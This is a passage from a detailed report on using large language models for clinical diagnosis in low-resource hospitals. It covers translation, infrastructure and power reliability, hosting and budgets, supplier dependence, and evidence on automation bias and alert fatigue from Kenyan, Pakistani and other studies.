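Retrieving guideline passages probably helps more with treatment than with diagnosis. Many guidelines have a chapter for each disease, so if the model's initial diagnosis is wrong, the software may retrieve the chapter on the wrong disease. An out-of-date guideline also leads to out-of-date advice, and the citation makes that advice look reliable.

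**Translation before the request.** Machine translation has become much better for some languages. In the Rwandan study, linguists left about 96% of GPT-4o's translations unchanged, but only 21% of those by a local tool. Experts in *HealMed* rated machine translations 4.50 out of 5 for accuracy in Swahili and 4.60 in Zulu. In *ArogyaSutra* (2026), practitioners gave translations into seven Indian languages an average of 4.27. The translated questions were tidy, and hurried notes with abbreviations would probably be harder to translate.

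Translation may add little for a strong model, since the Rwandan models lost only 0.15 points without it. It could help a small model much more, but good translation may require a large online model, and a hospital that can reach one could ask it for the diagnosis directly. PATH describes translating only the key parts of a request, which has improved accuracy and lowered costs in early work.

**Further training.** PATH reports that extra training on medical text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil improved accuracy by up to 15% in small pilots. Training on general medical text is less promising. In *AfriMed-QA*, medical models did worse than general ones of similar size, and in *HealMed*, MedGemma scored 47 points lower in Zulu than in English. A hospital should ask a supplier which languages and patients the training data covered, and not assume that a "medical" model is better.

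Training works well for narrow tasks. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to sort orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six broad groups, such as spinal or hip problems. These models clearly outperformed LLMs without task-specific training. But the method needs thousands of labelled notes, and a group such as "spinal" is much less specific than a full diagnosis.

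**Handing uncertain cases to a person.** Ali and colleagues also added software that withholds an answer if the model's confidence is low, the symptoms don't support the answer or the language looks risky. On 5,000 records, accepting every answer gave 71.5% accuracy. The software accepted 72.3% of the answers, and 84.4% of those were correct:

- Errors without the check: 28.5% of 5,000 = 1,425
- Errors among accepted answers: 15.6% of 3,615 = 564
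- Answers sent to a person: 5,000 − 3,615 = 1,385, of which about 861 were wrong

The check removed about 60% of the errors from the accepted answers, but a person had to review 28 of every 100 records, which would take seven hours at 15 minutes each. The 564 remaining errors would pass without a warning. The researchers tested the check only on past records. An LLM's stated confidence may also be less reliable than the scores of a model trained for one task.

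Most hospitals could sensibly start with a model that works in the language of the notes, add a short guideline summary, and then try retrieval if the summary is not enough. Few could afford to train the model further, and human review requires specialists with time to do it.

The hospital can test each step on 30 of its own cases, including some in which local guidelines differ from foreign ones. Clinicians should score the answers produced with and without that step, without being told which are which, and count the cases that get better or worse. The step probably helps if eight cases improve and one gets worse, but if five improve and three get worse, the difference could easily be chance.

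## Connectivity, equipment and the full cost

The models with the best test results run on their suppliers' computers, and hospitals use them over the internet. A ward that uses one needs electricity, a network connection, a computer near the patient and someone who can repair all of these.

### Power, network, computers and repairs

*Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings* (Vinci, Kwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of hospitals in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. Reliability varies widely by country. *Facility readiness for decentralized Package of Essential Noncommunicable Disease Interventions-Plus (PEN-Plus) care* quotes an earlier survey in which 87% of district hospitals in Tanzania, 75% in Zambia and 23% in Malawi always had electricity.

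Sensors give a more detailed picture than surveys. These are some of the measurements from health facilities that Vinci and colleagues publish:

| | Nigeria (93 facilities) | DR Congo (25) | Kenya (210) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages per day | 2.05 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Median length of an outage | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Voltage within 10% of normal | 27% | 74% | 87% |

A laptop's battery will outlast most of these outages, but the router loses power immediately, so it needs its own backup battery. Some outages are much longer, and in DR Congo a quarter lasted more than 81 minutes. *Barriers, facilitators and strategies for implementing on-site hospital solar power* reports that grid-connected facilities in LMICs go without power for a total of 50 to 4,600 hours a year, the upper figure being more than half the year. Bad voltage can also ruin equipment while the power is on,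 so a hospital with voltage like Nigeria's should buy stabilisers along with its computers.

A health facility can have electricity but no internet connection. In Puno, Peru, 98% of 414 facilities had a central electricity supply but only 20% had Wi-Fi or cable internet, according to *Healthcare facility readiness and availability for hypertension and type 2 diabetes care*. In Indonesia, 7% of 10,378 public health centres had no internet and another 14% had too little, while in Papua province almost half had none (Aisyah, Setiawan and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Internet Quality Across Public Health Centers in Indonesia*). Africa CDC's chief digital adviser told TechAfrica News (2026) that more than half of the continent's health facilities are not yet connected to power or the internet.

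Most of the facilities in these surveys are clinics and health posts, and hospitals probably do better. *Evaluation of Health Management Information System data quality and information use* reports that both hospitals in the Ethiopian town of Jimma had internet access in 2022, but none of the three health centres did. Even so, a hospital's connection may not reach its wards. *Health professionals' readiness for and factors influencing electronic medical record systems implementation* describes a 2024 survey of 384 staff at public hospitals in southern Ethiopia. Although 96% reported a standby generator, only 41% had a computer in their office, 5.5% had IT support and 3.6% had internet access at work.

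Keeping equipment running is a separate problem from buying it. *Between promise and practice* (2026) found outdated hardware and limited IT support in five South African district hospitals. Four had digital X-ray machines, but only two could store and send the images digitally. TechAfrica News reports that donors who supply computers rarely plan for repairs and replacements. In South Africa, the provincial Gauteng Legislature (2026) scheduled visits in September to investigate unreliable networks, poor Wi-Fi and underfunded upgrades.

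The connection a hospital needs depends on what it sends. If a typed record takes up 0.1 MB, 60,000 admissions a year would use only 6 GB. Ten photographed pages per patient, at 0.5 MB each, would use 300 GB. Scans would use even more. The median patient in VALID, the Johannesburg study, had 92 images. At 0.2 MB each, these would take almost two and a half minutes to upload at 1 megabit per second. They would also have exceeded xAI's limit of 10 MB per request, but not Anthropic's limit of 32 MB or OpenAI's of 50 MB. Most hospitals would send fewer images per patient than VALID did, but a hospital that pays for mobile data by the gigabyte should still start with text.

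Before buying anything, a hospital could spend two weeks testing the connection at several beds during the morning round and noting each time whether a working computer was within reach.

### Three places to run the model

A hospital can use a commercial model over the internet, run an open-weight model on a hospital or national server, or put a small model on a laptop or phone. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its numerical settings so that others can use it. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe an offline laptop system from Soroti University in Uganda.

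| | Commercial model online | Open-weight model on a server | Small model on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Any working computer | At least one large graphics processor, with cooling and backup power | 8 GB of memory, no graphics processor |
| Speed | Seconds to minutes, depending on the model and connection | Depends on the processors and the number of users | 46 seconds per step for Aletheia |
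| Accuracy on *HealMed*'s multiple-choice questions | 87–91% in English, 87–88% in Swahili | 75–80% in English, 39–59% in Swahili | Not tested on the same questions |
| Upkeep | The supplier maintains the model; the hospital retests it after changes | Engineers maintain the server and the model | Someone updates each laptop |
| If the internet fails | Stops | Continues on a hospital server; stops on a national one | Continues |

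The open models in *HealMed* were older than the commercial ones, so the table probably overstates how much accuracy a hospital would lose by running its own model today. The hospital should test a current open model on its own cases.

The hardware for a server depends mainly on the model's size. Developers can compress a model by storing its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, less precisely. This reduced Aletheia, which has 3.09 billion parameters, from 6.18 GB to 1.93 GB. At the same ratio, a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 17 GB and one with 72 billion about 45 GB, so either would fit on a single 80 GB graphics processor. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, would need about 420 GB, or at least six such processors. These figures exclude the additional memory that each user's request takes up.

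Buying a server is rarely the cheapest choice. A $40,000 server that lasts four years costs $10,000 a year before electricity and an engineer's salary. At two cents per admission, the model in VALID would cost $1,200 a year for 60,000 admissions. The better reasons to buy a server are that patient data can stay in the country and the model changes only when the hospital changes it. A national server would let many hospitals share engineers, but each hospital would still need a connection to it.

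### What the Aletheia evaluation shows

Aletheia shows that a language model can run on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection, but its evaluation is far too small to show whether the system can safely diagnose patients.

The system first gives possible diagnoses and questions to ask the patient, then recommends tests, and gives a likely diagnosis only after the clinician has entered the results. Each of these three steps takes 46 seconds, so together they take more than two minutes. Clinical officers in rural Uganda may have less than five minutes per patient, according to Walusimbi and colleagues. Aletheia can also handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, roughly 750 words, so a long ward file won't fit.

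The researchers scored the model's diagnoses on ten cases. The first diagnosis was correct in eight, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. The correct diagnosis was among the first three in all ten. But the researchers had generated most of the training data from 50 case templates and drew the test cases from the same templates, so the model may have scored well only because it had learned the templates.

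Aletheia did worst at recommending tests, scoring 20%, partly because the scoring counted acceptable alternatives as wrong. The model was also overconfident, especially about critical illnesses, so the screen shows a ranking instead of percentages. Two clinicians among the researchers are trying the system informally, and the team plans a study with at least 500 patients. Two of the researchers also run the company that intends to sell Aletheia.

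Aletheia cannot receive updates after installation. If national malaria treatment guidelines change, every laptop will keep giving the old advice until someone replaces its model by hand.

In this design, ordinary software checks each request before it reaches the model and refuses requests for prescriptions or drug doses. In a test with 21 requests, the software correctly refused 9 and allowed 12. This check would suit any of the three arrangements. Unlike an instruction to the model, it works the same way after the hospital changes models.

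### A budget for 60,000 admissions a year

The budget below is for an invented hospital that uses a commercial model once per admission. The model fees are based on VALID's costs per case, and the specialist's workload is based on the earlier example of 13.5 flags per 100 admissions. The price of backup power comes from Vinci and colleagues. Published prices for integration and training in LMIC hospitals are scarce, so the other prices, including wages, are assumptions that a hospital should replace with local quotes.

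| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | 60,000 × $0.02 to $0.50 | $1,200 to $30,000 |
| Data entry | 10 minutes per admission: 10,000 hours at $2 | $20,000 |
| Ward staff reading the answers | 3 minutes per admission: 3,000 hours at $6 | $18,000 |
| Specialist reviewing flags | 8,100 flags at 15 minutes: 2,025 hours at $15 | $30,400 |
| Integration with hospital records | $30,000 over three years, plus $5,000 a year for upkeep | $15,000 |
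| Technician | One salary | $6,000 |
| Computers | 40 at $450, replaced every three years | $6,000 |
| Backup power | One solar system with batteries | $2,500 |
| Network | Main line, mobile backup and Wi-Fi equipment | $3,600 |
| Training | 300 staff for 4 hours at $5 an hour | $6,000 |
| Evaluation | Yearly test on 150 cases, plus 20 answers checked each week | $8,800 |
| **Total** | | **$117,500 to $146,300** |

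The total is about $2.00 to $2.40 per admission. The model accounts for 1% of the total if it costs two cents a case and 21% if it costs 50 cents. Data entry, reading the answers and reviewing the flags together cost $68,400, which is 58% of the lower total and 47% of the higher one. A hospital whose staff already type their notes could avoid most of the data entry cost.

A cheaper model can also create extra work if it raises more false alarms. Moving from the 50-cent model to the two-cent one saves $28,800, but if the cheaper model wrongly flagged 20% of patients instead of 10%, the extra reviews would cost about $21,400, or three-quarters of the saving. Hospitals should therefore compare models' false-alarm rates as well as their fees.

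The cost of staff time depends on local wages. Bassett and colleagues cite a salary of about $1,200 a year for public-sector physicians in Nigeria, or roughly 67 cents an hour. At that rate, the 5,025 hours of reading and review would cost about $3,400 instead of $48,400, and the 50-cent model would make up 30% of the total. The time would still be hard to find, because reviewing the flags alone takes more than one full-time specialist.

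The solar estimate assumes a $15,000 system that lasts ten years, with one battery replacement and $500 a year for upkeep. Vinci and colleagues report that 5 kW systems with 12 kWh of battery storage, installed in primary care facilities, cost $10,000 to $19,000. If 40 laptops and the network equipment draw 1.3 kW, a full battery would run them for about nine hours. Many donors pay for installation but not maintenance, and such systems often stop working within a few years.

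Small hospitals pay more per patient. Integration, the technician, power, the network and evaluation cost $35,900 in this budget, or 60 cents per admission. A hospital with the same fixed costs but only 6,000 admissions would pay about $6 per admission. Hospitals that use the same record system could share the cost of integration and some of the testing.

A hospital may also not receive all the money approved for it. Public health facilities in Kenya received only 52% of their budgets in 2022/23, and rural ones 43%, according to the Ministry of Health's *Quality of Care Health Facility Assessment* (2026). A hospital that received 52% of the lower budget above would have about $61,000. Using the tool on fewer wards would then be safer than keeping it on every ward and no longer reviewing its answers. The budget leaves out possible savings, such as those from prescribing fewer antibiotics,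 because the evidence for them comes from outpatients.

### Dependence on one supplier

Bassett and colleagues note that model prices have fallen rapidly, but a hospital's bill can still go up. A supplier may withdraw a cheap model, or its replacement may use more tokens. In VALID, Gemini 3 Pro cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per token as GPT-5.1 but more than three times as much per case, mainly because it used many more tokens for each image. A hospital should therefore compare models by their price per case, using its own records.

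A replacement model can also give different answers for the same patients, so the hospital needs time to test it before the old one is withdrawn. Testing is easier if the model has a dated version, because the hospital can tell when it changes. VALID lists dated versions for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, but not for those from Google and xAI.

Donated credits are useful for a trial, but the hospital should know what it would have to pay without them. It could manage the loss of $1,200 in model credits, but if the same donor also paid for the data clerks and the technician, losing that donor would probably stop the tool. Afrobarometer's *Africa's health systems amid global aid contraction* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States ended or left in limbo about 65% of the awards that its aid agency, USAID, managed for the HIV programme PEPFAR. Smaller commitments can lapse too. In UNICEF's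 *The Gambia puts its health facilities on the map* (2026), a health centre worker says that the centre's internet connection, which staff had used to register births, is now "dormant".

A contract can reduce some of these risks. A hospital could ask for:

- **A price limit.** Fix the price per case for two years, including any donated period, and cap the monthly bill.
- **Notice of changes.** Require at least six months' warning before a model disappears, with both versions available while the hospital tests the new one.
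- **A way out.** Give the hospital ownership of its instructions, test cases and logs, in a format that another supplier can use.
- **Repair times.** State who fixes the connection to the records, how quickly, and what the supplier refunds if they don't.
- **Availability.** Agree on a minimum. A promise of 99% allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, and 99.9% allows about 9.

A single hospital has little bargaining power with a large AI company and will often buy through a local firm, which can't guarantee a model for longer than the AI company offers it. A health ministry that buys for many hospitals may get better terms. Hospitals can also ask for software that works with models from at least two companies, and test the second model every year. Power and network failures at the hospital may cause more downtime than the model does, and no contract with an AI supplier will prevent them.

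### When the connection fails

How much an outage matters depends on how the hospital uses the tool. A tool that checks ward files overnight as a second reader can send its requests when the connection returns. Its answer should show the time of the record it used, because the patient's condition may have changed since. An alert during a consultation can't wait, so the clinician has to work without it.

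The tool should clearly show when it is offline. If the model checks records in the background, a screen with no alert could mean either that it found no problem or that it never received the record. A grey symbol with the words "not checked" would prevent that confusion. The electronic records also need to keep working during outages. In *Assessing the feasibility of solar-powered digital health infrastructure*, 8 of 12 Kenyan facilities reported interruptions to their electronic records during power cuts. Staff in *Opportunities and Challenges of Implementing Solar-Powered Digital Health in Low-Resource Settings* considered it essential to be able to enter data offline and send it later.

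A small offline model used as a substitute could miss diagnoses that the usual model would catch. The hospital should test it separately and label its answers so staff know which model produced them. A one-page paper checklist of dangerous conditions and a specialist's telephone number are simpler substitutes and need no computer.

If the approved tool fails often, staff will improvise, and some may paste patients' notes into a chatbot on their own phones. *Between promise and practice* reports that staff in five South African hospitals already used WhatsApp groups as an informal information system. The hospital should give staff clear rules for outages and practise them by switching the tool off for a morning every few months.

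## Putting advice before clinicians without weakening their judgement

A tool that stays online can still fail if clinicians ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. Both happened at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, the source of the most detailed published record of how clinicians use such a tool.

### From a button to a background check

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, ran only when clinicians pressed a button. Over the first eight months, they used it in 56,050 of 258,106 visits (21.7%), according to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits during that time, and later reached the roughly 60% mentioned earlier. It also varied between clinics, from 41% at one to 81% at another in September 2024.

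Clinicians decided whether to press the button partly by how complex they thought the case was, so overconfident clinicians were less likely to ask for advice. Pressing it also interrupted the visit.

The 2025 version, the background checker described earlier, shows a green, yellow or red response at five points: after the vital signs and main complaint, after the history and examination, and when the clinician orders tests, enters a diagnosis or plans treatment. The clinician therefore enters a diagnosis before seeing the tool's response to it.

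Several faults appeared only when clinicians used the tool. An early design had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, which could produce another red alert before the clinician had finished typing. After the launch, simultaneous requests slowed the tool so much that some answers came too late, and engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds. OpenAI adds that the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings in children, although Penda doesn't routinely take them.

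A possibly more serious fault was that red alerts did not always appear on the screen in the first month. An infant with low oxygen levels died during that month, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts recommending oxygen. Hospitals should check that alerts appear on their own ward computers and record whether anyone opens them.

### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

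Penda measured uptake by the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last answer on at least one part of the visit was still red. For comparison, Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians who had no access to it. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little.

Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to coach colleagues every week. Managers used real cases in training sessions to show how an alert had improved care. They told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved and how that rate compared with their colleagues', and praised those who did well. Coaches also asked clinicians to type during the visit, because some had been writing notes after the patient had already collected the drugs. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda had made the tool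 faster and more reliable in the same weeks, so the whole fall can't be attributed to coaching. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

A weakness of this measure is that a clinician can clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes, whether or not they examined the patient again. By the end of the study, notes were about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the extra text probably records better care, but a hospital that sets a target for cleared alerts should also watch a few consultations.

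Few public hospitals could easily copy this. Coaching 300 staff for ten minutes a week each would take 2,600 hours a year, more than one full-time post, and the budget in the previous section allows only four hours of training per person. Even after Penda's coaching, clinicians in the later Kenyan trial fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed. A hospital that offers less support should expect its clinicians to ignore more alerts.

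### What access to a model adds on written cases

Clinicians who consult a model usually do better on vignettes. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 physicians in Pakistan, 58 of whom completed it. All had received training in AI before the researchers randomly assigned them to use conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4o. The physicians had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Without knowing which group an answer came from, experts scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

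The physicians scored an average of 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). They took about ten minutes per case either way. LUMS, a university in Lahore, led the trial, which has since been published in *Nature Health*.

Both groups received the 20 hours of training, so the trial measured the effect of access to a model among trained physicians and can't show how much the training contributed to the gain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The training, the physicians, the cases or the model might explain the difference in results.

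GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they must have missed or rejected some of its good suggestions. However, LUMS reports that the physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, which tended to involve warning signs or circumstances that the model had overlooked. Replacing the physicians' judgement with the model's would therefore have raised the average score but given worse answers in the cases where physicians did better.

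*Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* describes a similar trial with 249 physicians in three countries. Access to GPT-4o improved performance on vignettes by 18% in Kenya (95% confidence interval 12.7% to 23.2%), 10.7% in Indonesia (5.7% to 15.7%) and 7.2% in the Netherlands (3.7% to 10.7%), which narrowed the gap between Kenyan and Dutch physicians. Physicians who used the model more also improved more, although they may have differed in other ways. Access reduced the spread of scores in Kenya but increased it in Indonesia. A hospital therefore can't assume that its weakest clinicians will benefit most.

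According to Syfrah's copy of the trial registration, the Kenyan site was Aga Khan University Hospital, a private teaching hospital in Nairobi. None of these trials included clinical officers, who often make the first diagnosis in public hospitals. Vignettes also give clinicians facts that they would first have to find on a ward, so the gains with real patients are likely to be smaller.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

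A second Pakistani trial tested how physicians respond to bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes.

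Physicians who received the unchanged advice scored 84.9%, and those who received the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. The first diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

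This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, and 20 hours of training did not prevent it. Training may still have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. The advice contained an error in half the cases, which is far more than a hospital should accept from any tool.

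Other experiments suggest that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which incorrect AI advice lowered their accuracy well below what they achieved unaided. The paper also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

A study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, discussed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system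 was simulated and gave categories instead of text, so the exact figures won't carry over to ward diagnosis. But the order of events is realistic, since hospital staff will also see many good answers before a dangerous one.

### Harmful advice in 1,469 Kenyan records

The best evidence from real patient care is Agweyu and colleagues' safety review, which covers visits in which clinicians pressed a button to request advice from the first version of AI Consult. Kenyan physicians compared the notes written before the request, the model's response and the final notes.

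Hallucinations appeared in 50 responses (3.4%). In some, the model misread an abbreviation, such as "FGC", which meant "fair general condition" but which it took to mean female genital circumcision. In others, it misinterpreted a measurement. For example, it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

Potentially harmful recommendations appeared in 115 responses (7.8%). The reviewers considered 37 of these major and 78 minor. Clinicians appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, so it reached the final notes in 67. They did not act on it in the other 48. Penda's follow-up of these patients found no resulting harm.

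Safety concerns were far more common in the clinicians' own first notes, occurring in 547 visits. After the model's advice, clinicians fully removed the risk in 67 of these visits and partly removed it in 51. The paper's abstract describes the risk as fully removed in all 118, but its results give the split. In another 362 visits, the model gave helpful guidance but the clinician kept to the risky plan.

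There were more visits in which the tool reduced a risk than visits in which harmful advice got through, but fewer than twice as many. These counts don't account for how much worse a missed ectopic pregnancy is than a mild rash, so they can't show that the tool did more good than harm overall.

Agweyu and colleagues also calculate that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The difference may owe more to the effort of changing a plan than to poor judgement about the advice. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "follows" an endorsement by doing nothing, whereas following a correction means changing the plan and perhaps explaining the change to the patient.

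Other limitations could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. The study had no comparison group, and clinicians may have asked for help mainly with harder cases. Penda's patients were also outpatients, most of them young, and a wrong antibiotic for a cough does less damage than a wrong one for sepsis. The same rate of harmful advice could have worse consequences on a public ward.

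### Why "a clinician decides" is a weak safeguard

An advisory tool leaves every decision to a clinician, as suppliers often point out, but this protects patients only if the clinician can recognise a bad answer. In one of the Kenyan visits, a 28-year-old woman had pain in the lower right abdomen, and the model's response did not mention a pregnancy test. A clinician who has thought of ectopic pregnancy will order the test anyway, but one who needs the reminder, having thought only of appendicitis, will see nothing wrong with the response.

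Clinicians rated the first version's guidance in 31% of cases, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Yet the physicians in the safety review, who looked at visits from the same period, found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of responses. The two samples differ, and the reviewers had more time, but the gap is large. A hospital should not use a high approval rating as evidence of safety.

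A clinician's final check may catch few of a model's errors. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a clinician working alone would diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly and a model would diagnose 85. The model's 15 errors are mostly on difficult patients, and the clinician would diagnose only 6 of these 15 patients correctly. If the clinician defers to the model on half of those 6, the check corrects 3 errors and misses the other 12.

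The clinician still benefits from the tool:

- The clinician and the model agree on the right diagnosis: 70 − 6 = 64 patients
- The model is right, the clinician would have been wrong, and the clinician accepts the advice two-thirds of the time: ⅔ × 21 = 14 patients
- The model is wrong and the clinician keeps the right diagnosis: 3 patients

With the tool, clinicians therefore make 81 correct diagnoses, compared with 70 without it and 85 for the model alone. In the first Pakistani trial, assisted physicians also did better than unassisted ones but worse than the model. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical would save some of the 6 patients but lose some of the 14. To do better with both groups, clinicians need a way to tell which of the model's answers to doubt.

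A safeguard is stronger when it doesn't depend on the same clinician's knowledge. Ordinary software could prompt for a pregnancy test for every woman of childbearing age with abdominal pain, whatever the model's output or the clinician's opinion. A laboratory result or a call to a senior colleague also adds new information. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify, so the checks have to be quick. A clinician can check "Consider meningitis: the nurse noted a stiff neck at 6:40" against the file in a few seconds, but checking "Consider meningitis" alone may take a full examination, which a busy clinician might skip.

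### Asking for the clinician's own diagnosis first

Clinicians who write down a diagnosis before they see the model's can compare the two, and the hospital has a record of what changed. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a model. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, so they were still willing to revise a plan after committing to it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after getting access to a chatbot, and their accuracy rose.

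Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show that the order matters. However, showing the advice second adds little work where clinicians already record a diagnosis. A second reader that runs overnight can wait until the team has entered the ward diagnosis. At triage, where a nurse has only a minute or two, an extra step would be harder to justify.

### Showing reasons

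There is better evidence about the format of the answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy of the model's own answer | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
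|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a clear gain. Part of that gain may have come from better answers, since the model got one more case out of 20 right in this format than when it gave only a diagnosis. Adjusted for decision time and text length, the gain over no AI was 4.6 points.

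The poor result for the list is a problem for a ward that wants a differential diagnosis. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the study, adds that lists made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. But each case had a single correct answer, and the radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of experience. A clinical officer may gain more from a reminder of a condition they had not considered. A reasonable compromise is a short list that gives the findings for and against each diagnosis and the test that would confirm it or rule it out. No trial has compared that format with the others.

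*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. This fits the earlier finding that models can write good reasoning from incomplete records. Explanations are most useful when they quote facts that the clinician can check in the patient's file.

### Stating how uncertain the answer is

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the only trial here that tested a remedy directly against planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points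 higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The score was the average of ratings that three models from different families gave each recommendation, rather than ChatGPT's own confidence. This probably works especially well for planted errors, because the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. On real cases, models often make the same mistake, as the scoring models in the Johannesburg study did, so the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

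A hospital could test this on its own reference cases before showing the light to clinicians. If wrong answers get a green light nearly as often as right ones, the light will only add false reassurance. The method would add three model requests per patient, or about six cents if each costs two cents.

### Sending fewer alerts

Alert fatigue sets in when clinicians see so many warnings that they stop reading them. At the start of the Penda study, the model's first answer was red for at least one part of the visit in 45% of visits. At that rate, a clinician with 70 patients a day would see pop-ups for about 32 of them. The rate later fell to 35%, or about 25 patients, for clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% for those who could not.

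Some clinicians still complained. One reported getting red alerts for injections even after writing that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Another wrote that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management". The median visit was also longer, at 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. An extra 3.4 minutes for each of 70 patients would add about four hours a day. The later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may not be inevitable, but a hospital should time its own consultations.

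Korom and colleagues did not compare different numbers of alerts in a trial, so their advice on thresholds rests on experience. Their data do suggest which alerts are worth keeping. Physicians reviewed the notes without knowing what colour the model had given, and these are the shares of visits in which they found an error:

| Part of the visit | Last answer red | Last answer yellow | Last answer green |
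|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

For diagnosis and treatment, visits marked red had more errors, but for tests, errors did not vary with the colour. The red alerts for tests may therefore have interrupted clinicians without benefit, although few visits ended in red for tests, so the estimate is imprecise. A hospital could run the tool silently for a few weeks, make the same table and switch off the pop-ups for any category in which red visits have no more errors than green ones.

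Physicians found a diagnostic error in about one in five visits with a green tick for diagnosis. Staff should learn that the tick means "no alert", not "correct". A plain label such as "checked" might make that clearer.

Randomised vignette studies support giving step-by-step reasons and an independent uncertainty score. Asking for the clinician's diagnosis first and limiting alerts have weaker evidence, but they are inexpensive and unlikely to do harm. A hospital could reasonably start with these two measures and with reasons that quote the patient's file, then add the uncertainty score if it works on local cases.

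### Loss of skill

Even a tool that gives good advice may leave clinicians less able to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

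A fall of six percentage points is large, and these were experienced doctors. But the study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so a change in the patients, the workload or something else between the two periods may explain the fall. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also different from reasoning about a patient's history. The study is a good reason to look for the same effect with language models, but it doesn't show that they cause it.

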